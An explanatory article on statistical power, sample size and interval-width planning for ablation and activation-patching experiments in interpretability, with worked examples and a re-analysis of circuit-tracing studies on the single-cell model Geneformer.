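# Sample size, statistical power and computing cost in model-ablation experiments

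## How an ablation experiment works and why its results vary

In a model-ablation experiment, a researcher disables one part of a trained neural network, runs the network again and measures what changes, to learn what that part does. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their answers. Researchers use it to decide which parts matter for a behaviour, such as recalling a fact or matching a verb to its subject, and to map the *circuit*, the set of parts and connections that carry out the behaviour. They test a limited number of inputs and make a statistical inference about inputs in general, and its reliability depends a good deal on how many inputs they test.

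### One ablation, step by step

Most of the networks in these experiments are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and an MLP block, which processes each token separately. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes the layers as sharing one communication channel, which every head and block reads from and adds its output to. At the end, the network gives each possible next token a score, called a logit.

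The *component* under test can be any of these parts, a single neuron, or a connection between two parts. The researcher first does a clean run, in which the unmodified network processes an input such as the prompt "The Colosseum is in". The researcher then runs the network again on the same prompt, but replaces the output of one attention head with zeros and lets everything after it recompute. Researchers often compare the two runs by their logit difference, which here is the score for "Rome" minus the score for "Paris". If it was 4.0 in the clean run and 3.1 with the head switched off, the *per-input effect* of that ablation is −0.9. Each run of the network on one input is a *forward pass*, so this measurement took two, though the researcher can reuse the clean run to test every other component on this prompt.

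Results depend on the choice of measure. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend the logit difference over the probability of the right answer, partly because using probability can miss components that make that answer less likely.

### What goes in the component's place

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that zero is an arbitrary replacement for a component's activity, since it has no special meaning in the network. They consider it slightly more principled to use the component's average activity over a dataset (mean ablation). A third option, *activation patching*, is to copy in the same component's activity from a different input.

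Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, explain why the choice of replacement value changes the result. Replacing a component's output deletes the information it carried about the input. The new value can also mislead later layers or clash with everything else they receive, which Li and Janson call spoofing. To separate the two effects, they searched for the constant replacement that does the least harm. Any constant deletes the same information, so the extra harm from a worse one must be spoofing. They tried this on indirect object identification, a standard test in which a sentence names John and Mary, says that John gave something away, and leaves the model to supply "Mary". For the median component of GPT-2 small, an early language model, the best constant did 11.1% of the damage of zeroing and 33.0% of the damage of mean ablation, so most of the damage from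 zeroing was spoofing.

Patching in activity from a well-matched input disturbs the rest of the model less. Zhang and Nanda describe the method as three forward passes. The first is a clean run on "The Eiffel Tower is in", during which the internal activity is stored. The second is a corrupted run on the same sentence with the Colosseum as its subject. The third repeats the corrupted run with one component's activity restored from the clean run. If the model predicts "Paris" again, that component carries something that distinguishes the two landmarks. The method will not detect a component that encodes only that the prompt is an English sentence about a place, because both prompts share that property.

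Patching also works in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, and the two directions can disagree. If the answer needs two components jointly, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one repairs nothing. If either component is enough by itself, restoring one repairs the answer, but corrupting only one does not break it. A patching score is therefore specific to the intervention and setting used. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that patching one place at a time generally cannot reveal whether a head's effect would stay the same if another head changed. When they tested one pair of heads in GPT-2 small directly, the effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run, a result they treat as exploratory.

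### Features, and cells in place of prompts

Single neurons are awkward components to ablate because many respond to several unrelated things. Researchers can instead train a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that expresses a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions from a much larger dictionary. Each direction is called a *feature*, and ideally it matches something a person can name.

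The method has spread to models of biology such as Geneformer, a transformer that processes cells instead of text. Its input is one cell's gene-expression profile, which measures how active each gene is in that cell. In *Scaling and quantization of large-scale foundation model enables resource-efficient predictions*, Chen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) scale each gene's activity by that gene's typical level, sort the genes from highest to lowest scaled activity, and give the model up to 4,096 of them in order. Each gene is treated like a token and each cell like a prompt. The model was trained on about 104 million cells to predict genes hidden from the list.

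In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026), Ihor Kendiukhov trained an autoencoder on each of Geneformer's 18 layers. Each autoencoder represents the 1,152 numbers at a gene position using a dictionary of 4,608 features, of which 32 may be active at a time. Of the features in use, 52.4% matched at least one entry in databases of known biology. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) describes how to assign such labels by taking the 50 genes that align best with a feature's direction and checking whether they are over-represented in a known process.

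Ablating a feature takes a little more care than ablating a head. In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Kendiukhov (2026) first runs the model on one cell without altering it. At the chosen layer, an autoencoder translates the activity into features. Kendiukhov sets one feature to zero, translates the features back, and adds only the resulting difference to the original activity, so that anything the autoencoder reproduces badly stays as it was. The altered activity then runs through the remaining layers, where other autoencoders measure how much each later feature has changed. Ablating one feature in the first layer gives an effect on 4,608 features in each of 17 later layers, or 78,336 numbers per cell, instead of a single logit difference. Kendiukhov averaged these effects over 200 cells.

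### Where chance comes in

A chatbot's replies vary because the software draws each word at random in proportion to the network's scores, but an ablation study usually reads the scores or the internal activity directly. Asiaee (2026) states in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* that everything the network computes is deterministic for a fixed input and a fixed intervention. The result becomes random, and so needs statistics, only when the researcher samples the inputs and the interventions.

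The −0.9 is exact, but it describes only the Colosseum prompt. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) write that earlier circuit work often probed a single sample, which gave little insight into how a model handles a task as a whole, and that researchers then moved to averaging over many samples. Zhang and Nanda, for instance, averaged their indirect-object experiments over 500 prompts. Researchers want to know the *mean effect* over a whole population of inputs, but they have results only for the inputs they ran.

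Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, write this out. Let $x$ be an input and $x'$ its counterfactual, the altered input that supplies the replacement activity. Let $M_e(x)$ be the activity of component $e$ on input $x$, and let $Y(x, m)$ be the output measure when the network runs on $x$ with that component held at $m$. The per-input effect is

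$$S(e, x, x') = Y(x, M_e(x')) - Y(x, M_e(x)).$$

The quantity of interest, which statisticians call the estimand, is its expectation over the population $\mathcal{D}$ of such pairs. The estimate is the plain average over the $n$ pairs in hand:

$$\mu_e = \mathbb{E}_{(x,x')\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[S(e,x,x')], \qquad \hat{\mu}_e = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S(e, x_i, x'_i).$$

In zero ablation, the replacement is a constant, so only $x$ varies. In patching, the effect for the same prompt also varies with the choice of counterfactual.

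Circuit discovery then applies a selection rule to the estimated means of all components or connections, typically keeping those with the largest means. A published circuit is therefore also an estimate, and errors in the means can change which components or connections it includes.

How much the effects of an ablation differ between inputs depends on what one ablates. Li and Subramani used a fast approximation to patching to score every component on each of 1,000 examples per task, and kept the top 10% of components for each example. The median share of an example's selection that also appeared in at least half the examples was 88.6% for attention heads and MLP blocks, but 3.9% for single neurons. An average over inputs therefore describes most individual cases fairly well for heads and blocks, but hardly any for neurons.

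An ablation's result depends on the population of prompts as much as on the component removed. When Wu and colleagues traced individual circuits in GPT-2 small for subject–verb agreement, the sentence templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost nothing in common. An average over both groups depends on how many prompts of each kind the dataset contains, and it may describe neither group.

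### Ten inputs worked by hand

Suppose a researcher ablates the same attention head on ten prompts drawn at random from a population and records the change in logit difference for each prompt. The numbers are invented, and the first is for the Colosseum prompt.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | −0.9 | −0.4 | 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.7 | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.8 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
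| Distance from mean | −0.6 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Squared | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.04 |

The effects add up to −3.0, so the sample mean is −0.3. Their squared distances from the mean add up to 1.44. Dividing by nine, one less than the number of prompts, gives 0.16. This is the usual correction for having estimated the mean from the same data. The square root of 0.16 is the standard deviation, 0.4, which describes how much the effect varies from prompt to prompt.

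The *standard error* is how far the sample mean would typically land from the population mean if the researcher kept drawing new sets of ten inputs. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of inputs, here 0.4/√10, or about 0.13.

The *standardized effect*, $d$, is the mean divided by the standard deviation, here −0.3/0.4 = −0.75. It has no units, so it can be used to compare a change in logits with a change in some feature's activity. Méloux and colleagues computed exact effects input by input for the connections of GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation was often close to half the mean. That corresponds to a $d$ of about 2 in size, a much steadier effect than the invented one.

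The mean of −0.3 is about 2.4 standard errors from zero. With ten independent inputs, the ordinary t-test requires at least 2.26 for significance at the customary 5% level, so the head's effect is significant, but only just. The p-value is about 0.04, meaning that if the population mean were zero, roughly 4% of such experiments would give a result at least this extreme.

The researcher can still report an effect that doesn't exist or miss one that does. The first error is a *false positive*, and a test at the 5% level produces one in about 5% of cases where the population mean is zero. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares patching results from 50 prompt pairs with results from 100. Of 119 tests, 5 found a difference at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce about 6. The median change in the peak effect was 0.010 on a scale of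 probability differences, so 50 pairs were enough in that case.

A *false negative* occurs when the test misses a real effect. *Power* is the probability that the test detects a real effect of a given size. If the head's true mean effect is −0.3 and the true standard deviation is 0.4, another researcher with ten fresh prompts would get a significant result only a little over half the time, so the first researcher was somewhat lucky to get one.

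Few interpretability papers report their statistical power, but *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) does. The study found no reliable evidence that circuits traced on rare tokens do a different job from circuits traced on common ones. Its test had 80% power only for an advantage of at least 0.013 to 0.026 in accuracy, depending on the model, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

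### What "no effect" means

Here, "no effect" means a population mean of zero. Suppose a head raises the logit difference by 0.5 on half of all prompts and lowers it by 0.5 on the other half. Its mean effect is zero, so a test that finds no effect is correct, even though the head matters on every prompt. Refuting the claim that a component has no effect on any input requires no statistics. Because the network is deterministic, one input with a change larger than rounding error is enough. By that standard, the first prompt already showed that the invented head matters, and the other nine helped to settle whether it pushes in one direction on average.

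A mean that differs from zero can still be uninteresting. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists interpretability methods that return plausible explanations for networks with random weights. Its title refers to a brain-imaging study whose standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. Some of the interpretability findings vanish after a proper statistical correction. In the harder cases, the effects would pass any test against zero, but a randomized network gives effects just as large. For those, the paper recommends comparing the results with the same analysis run on a copy of the network with scrambled weights.

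## How the number of inputs sets the smallest detectable effect

With ten prompts, the invented head in the worked example had only slightly better than an even chance of giving a significant result. The number of prompts needed depends on how much the effect varies from input to input and how small an effect the researcher wants to detect.

### From the standard error to the detectable effect

Suppose the inputs are independent and the per-input effects have standard deviation $s$. Variances of independent quantities add, so the sum of $n$ effects has variance $ns^2$. Dividing the sum by $n$ to get the mean divides the variance by $n^2$, leaving $s^2/n$. The standard error of the mean is the square root of this variance, $s/\sqrt{n}$.

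Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, goes from there to a sample size for tests of language models, and the same steps work for ablations. With enough inputs, the sample mean follows a normal distribution around the true mean. If the true mean is zero, the sample mean lands more than 1.96 standard errors away from zero in 5% of experiments, so a two-sided test at the 5% level calls anything beyond that line significant. Now let the true mean be $\delta$. In 20% of experiments the sample mean falls short of $\delta$ by more than 0.84 standard errors. For the test to succeed in the other 80%, $\delta$ has to lie 0.84 standard errors beyond the line:

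$$\delta_{\min} = (z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} = (1.96 + 0.84)\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} \approx \frac{2.80\,s}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

This is the *minimum detectable effect*, where $\alpha$ is the significance level, $\beta$ is the accepted chance of missing the effect, and each $z$ is the corresponding quantile of the standard normal distribution. Dividing by $s$ gives the smallest detectable standardized effect, $d_{\min} = 2.80/\sqrt{n}$. Solving for $n$ gives the number of inputs needed to detect a chosen $d$, about $7.85/d^2$.

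The limit isn't sharp. An effect half the size of $\delta_{\min}$ still comes out significant in about 29% of experiments.

| Inputs | Detectable $d$, normal formula | Detectable $d$, t-test | Detectable effect if $s$ = 0.4 | Half-width of 95% interval, in units of $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| 200 | 0.198 | 0.199 | 0.080 | 0.139 |
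| 500 | 0.125 | 0.126 | 0.050 | 0.088 |
| 1,000 | 0.089 | 0.089 | 0.035 | 0.062 |

The t-test figures are slightly larger because the researcher has to estimate $s$ from the same inputs. The difference matters at 10 or 20 inputs but hardly at all at 200. The column for $s$ = 0.4 gives the results as changes in logit difference for the invented head.

The smallest detectable effect is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many inputs. Kendiukhov lists the 200 cells per condition as a limit on detecting weak effects in Geneformer, and suggests using 500 to 1,000, which would take substantial computation. According to the table, going from 200 cells to 1,000 would lower the detectable $d$ from 0.20 to 0.09, a factor of 2.2 for five times the runs. This gain applies to significance tests, but Kendiukhov's rule for reporting an effect is a fixed cutoff of 0.5. Extra cells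 make the estimated effect more precise without changing that cutoff.

An effect that varies little across inputs, relative to its mean, can be detected with very few inputs. The connections that Méloux and colleagues measured in GPT-2 small often had a $d$ of about 2, and five inputs are enough to detect an effect of that size more than 80% of the time.

### Running the clean and ablated model on the same input

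All of this assumes $s$ is the spread of the *differences* between the clean and ablated runs on the same prompt. It would be a much worse experiment to run the clean model on one set of prompts and the ablated model on another, then compare the two averages.

Write $A$ for the ablated score on an input and $C$ for the clean score. With $n$ separate inputs in each group, the difference between the averages has variance $(\mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(C))/n$. With both runs on the same $n$ inputs, it has variance

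$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(C) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, C)}{n}.$$

The covariance is large and positive whenever the two runs agree on which inputs are easy. Miller recommends pairing for comparisons between two language models, and calls the reduction in variance "free". In the article's example, the scores of the two models correlate at 0.5 and pairing halves the variance. (Miller prints a reduction of one third, an arithmetic slip which also raises the sample size in a later example from 727 questions to 969.)

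An ablated network is much more similar to its clean version than two different models are to each other, so pairing improves precision more here than in comparisons between models. Suppose the clean logit difference has a standard deviation of 2.0 across prompts, because some prompts are much easier than others, and the head's effect has a standard deviation of 0.4, independent of how easy the prompt is. The ablated scores then have variance 4.00 + 0.16 = 4.16, and the correlation between the two runs is 0.98. The paired difference has variance 0.16, and the unpaired difference has variance 8.16, which is 51 times as large. An unpaired experiment would therefore need 510 prompts in each group to match the precision of ten paired prompts.

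Pairing also changes what $d$ means. The invented head's mean effect of −0.3 gives a $d$ of −0.75 when divided by the standard deviation of the differences, but only −0.15 when divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The usual labels, such as "medium" for a $d$ of 0.5, come from comparisons of separate groups, so a "medium" paired effect can be small relative to the variation in the scores. Kendiukhov uses the paired design and keeps a running mean and variance of the difference in every later feature. Kendiukhov calls the denominator of $d$ a pooled standard deviation, a term more common for separate groups, but the running variance described in the paper is the variance of the differences.

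Ablation studies that read logits or internal activity have another advantage over ordinary chatbot tests, because they avoid the noise that comes from a model answering differently each time it replies. Repeating an input therefore gains nothing. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates this answer noise from the noise that comes from which questions a test contains. In paired comparisons the answer noise was typically larger, so averaging several answers to each question can raise the power of a chatbot test considerably. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites the same work as showing that paired analysis can be several times more powerful.

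### Features that are rarely active

Setting a feature to zero changes nothing on an input where it was already zero. If a feature is active in 2% of cells, a sample of 200 contains about 4 cells that give any information about its effect. The measured difference is exactly zero for the other 196 or so.

If 2% of cells are informative, a sample of 20 contains 0.4 informative cells on average. The chance that it contains none is 0.98²⁰, or 67%, compared with about 2% for a sample of 200. The ablation would therefore have no measurable effect in about two-thirds of 20-cell samples, however important the feature is in the cells that use it.

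The zeros also hold down $d$. Take the most favourable case, in which ablating the feature changes a later one by exactly the same amount $m$ in every cell where it is active. If the active share is $p$, the mean effect over all cells is $pm$ and the standard deviation is $m\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so

$$d = \sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}},$$

which is 0.14 for $p$ = 0.02. A perfectly reliable effect therefore falls below the 0.20 that 200 cells can detect, and the formula asks for about 385 cells. (The normal approximation is poor with so few non-zero values, so 385 is only a rough guide.) Analysing the active cells alone removes the zeros, but four cells detect only a $d$ of about 2.1 or more among themselves. It also changes the quantity under study, from the mean effect in all cells to the mean effect where the feature is in use.

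It is hard to tell from the published figures how often this happens in Geneformer. Only 0.7% of features may be active at any one gene position, but a cell has up to 4,096 positions, so a feature that is rare by position can still be active in most cells. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* traced every feature in one layer with an activation frequency of at least 0.001, using 20 cells. If that frequency counts positions, a feature at the threshold is active at about four positions per full-length cell when its activity is spread evenly. If the activity comes in clumps of 40 positions, the feature is active in only about one cell in ten, or about two of the 20 cells. The later features whose changes the study records can also be rare, which further reduces the information.

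### A power calculation from circuit research

Readers can check Makou and colleagues' power calculation by hand. They traced circuits in five language models on a copying task, using tokens from four frequency bands and a control mixture. Each of these five conditions had three independent sets of sequences, which gave 15 circuits per model. If the circuits were specialised, each should do better on its own kind of token than circuits traced on other kinds. To test this, they took each circuit's accuracy on its own condition and subtracted the mean accuracy of the other conditions' circuits on that same condition. This is a paired design with $n$ = 15, and the difficulty of the test data cancels out.

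The standard deviation of the 15 differences ranged from 0.019 to 0.039, depending on the model. The test looked for an advantage in one direction only, so the 5% line lies at 1.645 standard errors instead of 1.96, and the multiplier is 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.49. This gives

$$2.49 \times \frac{0.019}{\sqrt{15}} = 0.012 \quad\text{and}\quad 2.49 \times \frac{0.039}{\sqrt{15}} = 0.025.$$

The published range is 0.013 to 0.026. With only 15 observations, the t correction raises the multiplier to about 2.62, which reproduces both figures.

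Makou and colleagues call the result a nominal estimate of sensitivity, not a guarantee. The 15 differences cluster within three draws and share source circuits, so treating them as independent is only an approximation. If the differences tend to rise and fall together, the smallest detectable advantage is larger than 0.026 for the noisiest model. The calculation also concerns means, whereas the paper's test compares ranks.

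The test found that circuits had an advantage of 0.016 to 0.029 on their own condition, with p-values of 0.028 or less in all five models. Makou and colleagues still see no reliable evidence of separate mechanisms, because the advantage was only 3–19% of the boost to accuracy on a circuit's own condition and disappeared under zero ablation.

Their paper has a second power calculation, for how many times to redraw the inputs. Circuits from the same band shared slightly more connections than circuits from different bands, by 0.013 to 0.032 on the Jaccard index (connections in both circuits divided by connections in either). Three draws gave at least 89% power to detect that gap in four models but only 69% in the fifth, Pythia-1b, which would need five draws to reach 80%. This calculation treated the observed gap as the true one. The accuracy calculation was much safer because it needed only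 a standard deviation.

### Why a pilot cannot supply the effect size

Liu and Yamamoto (2026), in *How Much Should You Trust Your Power Calculation Results?*, treat the result of a power calculation as an estimate with its own error. Researchers often run a small pilot study and use the observed effect size $d$ to calculate the sample size $n$ they need. Because the formula divides by $d^2$, a modest error in a small $d$ produces a large error in $n$.

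The article's main example is an experiment with two separate groups and a true standardized effect of 0.125, which needs 2,008 participants. The article simulates a thousand pilots of 100 participants each. The sample sizes calculated from these pilots have a median of 112, and the middle 90% run from 12 to 7,109. These figures look wrong, because the simulated pilots scatter about four times as widely as the article's own variance formula implies. Recalculating with that formula gives a median near 1,200 and a range of roughly 150 to 135,000, so the conclusion still clearly holds.

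A small pilot can lead an ablation study to use too few inputs. If the true $d$ is 0.2, the study needs about 200 inputs. A pilot with 20 inputs estimates $d$ with a standard error of about 0.22, so an estimate of 0.42 would not be unusual. A study planned from that estimate would use only 44 inputs.

Going ahead only when the pilot looks promising doesn't help. Liu and Yamamoto consider researchers who continue only if the pilot's mean lies between one and two standard errors from zero. Under that rule the formula always asks for between two and eight times the size of the pilot, whatever was in the data, so the researchers could have worked out the range without running it. They would also drop many good projects. With a true effect of 0.25 and a pilot of 100, the chance that the pilot looks too weak to pursue is about 40%. (The article prints 50%, because its calculation centres the pilot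 results on 0.2 instead of 0.25.)

A pilot is still useful for estimating the standard deviation. With 20 inputs and roughly normal effects, the estimate of $s$ is typically off by about 16%, which shifts the required $n$ by about a third. Liu and Yamamoto recommend calculating the minimum detectable effect for the largest feasible sample, converting it to real units with the pilot's standard deviation, and asking whether an effect of that size would matter.

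In *Power Analysis is Essential*, Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026) are more willing to use past results, but they have thousands of them. They study A/B tests, in which a website randomly shows each visitor one of two versions of a page, and they know from company records that most changes move the outcome by less than 1%. Their rule for the size of each group is $n \approx 16\sigma^2/\delta^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation within a group. This is the formula above with 7.85 doubled to about 16, because each of the two groups adds its own variance.

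In a published test with 919 visits, rounding the corners of a page's elements raised the click rate by 55%. Repeat tests on three websites with about 2 to 3 million users each found increases of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none of them significant. The original result was almost certain to be exaggerated, because the test had too few visits to detect a small effect. The control group's click rate was 7.2% and the standard error was about 1.9 percentage points, so only an increase of around 50% or more could have reached significance.

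Small ablation studies have the same problem. The last column of the table also gives the smallest *observed* $d$ that is significant at the 5% level, which is 0.47 with 20 inputs. If the true $d$ is 0.2, every significant result from 20 inputs either overstates it by a factor of at least 2.3 or has the wrong sign.

### When almost any effect is significant

Very large samples cause the opposite problem, because they can make even a tiny effect statistically significant. Kendiukhov compared the circuits found in Geneformer with data from real cells in which biologists had turned genes down one at a time (CRISPR interference). If the model had learned which genes control which, a strong predicted influence of one gene on another should go with a strong measured response. Across 282,250 gene pairs, the rank correlation between predicted and measured strength was only 0.038, but its p-value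 was below 10⁻⁹².

A correlation near zero has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, here 0.0019, so 0.038 is about 20 standard errors from zero. By the same arithmetic as before, the comparison had 80% power to detect a correlation of only 0.005. But the predicted ranks account for only about 0.14% of the variation in the measured ones ($0.038^2 \approx 0.0014$). Kendiukhov calls the correlation "biologically negligible", and the other checks support this. The direction of the effect was right for 56.4% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Kendiukhov also tested the 599 source genes one by one and found a significant overlap between predicted and actual targets for 36 of them, compared with about 30 expected by chance.

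The p-value probably overstates the evidence, because the 282,250 pairs come from those 599 source genes and are not independent. In the extreme case where each source gene counts as one observation, 0.038 is less than one standard error from zero.

### Planning for power or for interval width

Cases like this one are part of the argument against planning studies around power. Higgs and Amrhein (2025), in *Giving less power to statistical power*, object that the chance of a significant result is 80% only if the true effect is exactly the assumed one and every other assumption of the model is correct. They also object to defining success as a significant result. They want researchers to decide beforehand which effects are large enough to matter and which are too small, then choose a sample size that gives an interval narrow enough to distinguish them.

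One example is a drug for high blood pressure. A reduction of 10 units or more is clinically relevant, one below 6 is not, and anything in between is unclear. An interval narrower than 4 units cannot include both relevant and irrelevant reductions, so that is the width to plan for. *The Win Ratio at the Design Stage of Clinical Trials* (2025) similarly argues that many studies don't feed directly into a yes-or-no decision and that limited recruitment can make adequate power unrealistic, whereas a trial can always aim to estimate an effect with a stated precision.

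For the invented head, a researcher might decide that a change of 0.3 in the logit difference matters and a change below 0.2 does not. The 95% interval should then be at most 0.1 wide, or 0.05 on each side of the mean. Setting $1.96 \times 0.4/\sqrt{n}$ equal to 0.05 gives 246 prompts, or about 248 with the t correction.

*StatClaim* (2026), which describes a system for specifying study designs formally, says that a target for the width of a confidence interval must state the method for computing the interval, the confidence level, the assumed values behind the plan and the greatest acceptable width. The target can also include an assurance, which is a minimum probability that the interval will be that narrow. An assurance is useful because the width depends on the standard deviation in the new sample, which may exceed the assumed 0.4. With 248 prompts, the interval meets the target only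 about half the time. An assurance of 80% requires roughly 270 prompts if the effects are close to normally distributed.

The required sample size depends heavily on the metric. According to *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026), a typical study needs about 250 images for an interval 0.05 wide around the mean Dice score, which measures how well a predicted outline overlaps the true one. For balanced accuracy, a measure of correct classification, a typical study needs about 1,000. A quarter of the outlining studies would need fewer than 50.

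Planning by power and planning by interval width are nearly the same mathematically. The minimum detectable effect is 2.80 standard errors and the half-width of the interval is 1.96, so the first is always 1.43 times the second. Higgs and Amrhein acknowledge that planning by width can amount to a power calculation if the researcher only checks whether the interval contains zero. Kohavi and colleagues put little weight on the p-values of their own replications and more on how small the effects were. Power seems the better guide for a screen that has to keep or discard each of thousands of features, because the researcher needs to know how many real effects the screen will miss. An interval suits a claim about how much one component matters, and it would have made the weakness of the 0.038 correlation obvious.

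Either way, the researcher has to say what size of effect would matter. If nobody can, Higgs and Amrhein think it more honest to admit that no sample size can be justified and to call the study exploratory. Much feature ablation has this problem. A change in logit difference can turn a right answer into a wrong one, but it is hard to say how large a change in one internal feature's activity would affect anything the model does.

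## Tracing Geneformer with 200 cells and with 20 cells

In two studies from 2026, Kendiukhov ablated features in Geneformer and recorded which later features changed. The first, selective study ablated 120 well-annotated features, each over 200 cells. The second, exhaustive study ablated nearly every feature in one layer, each over 20 cells. Both report *edges*, which are causal links from an ablated feature to a later one. The exhaustive study found far fewer edges per ablated feature and suggests the smaller cell count as a possible reason. The published figures are detailed enough to check this explanation, and they point to other causes.

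### The two designs

The selective study used 30 features from each of layers 0, 5, 11 and 15 (Geneformer's 18 layers are numbered from 0 to 17). Kendiukhov scored features by how many entries they matched in five databases of known biology, giving stronger matches more weight, and picked the highest scorers. The cells were untreated K562 cells, a leukaemia line grown in culture, so they resemble each other far more than cells from different tissues do.

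For each pair of an ablated feature and a later feature, the study calculates $d$, the standardized effect on the later feature, and the consistency, the share of cells in which the later feature changes in the same direction as the mean change. A pair counts as an edge if $|d|$ is above 0.5 and the consistency is above 70%.

| Layer of ablated features | Later layers measured | Edges | Edges per ablated feature | Lowest and highest feature | Edges per feature per later layer |
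|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 73,769 | 2,459 | 382–8,028 | 145 |
| 5 | 12 | 41,684 | 1,389 | 533–4,703 | 116 |
| 11 | 6 | 30,981 | 1,033 | 321–3,536 | 172 |
| 15 | 2 | 18,438 | 615 | 79–3,257 | 307 |

The last column is the number of edges per ablated feature divided by the number of later layers. About 80% of the edges in the study's combined graph are negative, so ablating the earlier feature usually reduced the later feature's activity. One of the strongest edges ($d$ = −3.47) runs from a DNA-repair feature in layer 0 to a layer 6 feature for the kinetochore, the structure that attaches chromosomes to the cell's division machinery.

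The exhaustive study ablated features only in layer 5, where it covered all 4,065 that were active at a frequency of at least 0.001. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* reports 4,576 features in use in that layer, so the study covered 89% of them. The study used the same 20 randomly chosen K562 cells for every feature and measured the response only in layers 6, 11 and 17. Using the same rules for an edge, it found 1,393,850 edges, or an average of 343 per ablated feature.

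In the selective study, Kendiukhov suggests 500 to 1,000 cells for weak effects, calls the two thresholds "somewhat arbitrary", and expects other values to change the number of edges but probably not the qualitative conclusions. The exhaustive study says that 20 cells give less power for small effects, which "may explain" why it found 343 edges per feature when the selective study found 1,737. It lists the smaller number of later layers as a separate limitation, without connecting it to the lower edge count.

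### What the 0.5 cutoff does to weak effects

Neither paper includes a power calculation, so the percentages in the next table are not Kendiukhov's. They follow from the t-distribution, assuming that the cells are independent, the per-cell effects are normally distributed, and $d$ is the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. The first two columns of percentages show how often an ordinary test at the 5% level detects the effect. The others show how often the estimated $d$ exceeds 0.5, ignoring the consistency rule for now.

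| True $d$ | Significant, 20 cells | Significant, 200 cells | Above 0.5, 20 cells | Above 0.5, 200 cells | Above 0.5, 1,000 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 14% | 80% | 11% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 25% | 99% | 21% | 0.4% | under 0.1% |
| 0.4 | 40% | over 99.9% | 35% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 56% | over 99.9% | 51% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 72% | over 99.9% | 67% | 91% | 99.9% |
| 0.8 | 92% | over 99.9% | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

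If the true $d$ is 0.3, an ordinary test with 200 cells almost always detects the effect, but the estimate passes the 0.5 cutoff less than 1% of the time. With 1,000 cells it passes even less often, because the estimate tends to be closer to 0.3. With 20 cells it passes about 21% of the time (19% if the researcher knew the standard deviation exactly), because the estimate is so noisy. Any estimate that passes overstates the effect by at least two-thirds.

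The same cutoff is a much stricter test of significance with 200 cells than with 20. An estimated $d$ of 0.5 lies $0.5\sqrt{n}$ standard errors from zero. With 20 cells that is 2.2 standard errors, just above the 2.09 required by the usual 5% test. With 200 cells it is 7.1, far more than chance would plausibly produce for a single pair.

Using 500 to 1,000 cells, as advised, would therefore not reveal weak effects under the present rule, but it would sort pairs near the cutoff more accurately. With 200 cells, the cutoff wrongly discards 9% of pairs with a true $d$ of 0.6, compared with 0.1% with 1,000 cells. The larger sample would similarly reduce the share of pairs with a true $d$ of 0.4 that pass by chance.

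A fixed cutoff is still reasonable if an effect below 0.5 is too small to matter, but then 200 cells are already enough for most purposes, and missing weak effects isn't a limitation of the study. If weaker effects do matter, lowering the cutoff takes little computation. The selective study keeps each pair's mean and variance, so anyone with the full results can multiply $d$ by $\sqrt{200}$ to get an ordinary t-statistic without running the model again. A screen of this many pairs would need a stricter significance threshold than 5%, but it could still detect effects in much of the range between 0.2 and 0.5.

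### The cutoff also depends on how similar the cells are

Whether an edge passes a cutoff on $d$ depends on the standard deviation of the effect as much as on its mean. Kendiukhov repeated the tracing with 200 cells of 88 types from immune tissue, kidney and lung, using autoencoders trained on several tissues. Each ablated feature in layer 0 had 75 edges to layer 5 with these mixed cells, compared with 236 with K562 cells and the same autoencoders. A link between two DNA-damage features weakened from a $d$ of −3.84 to −1.30.

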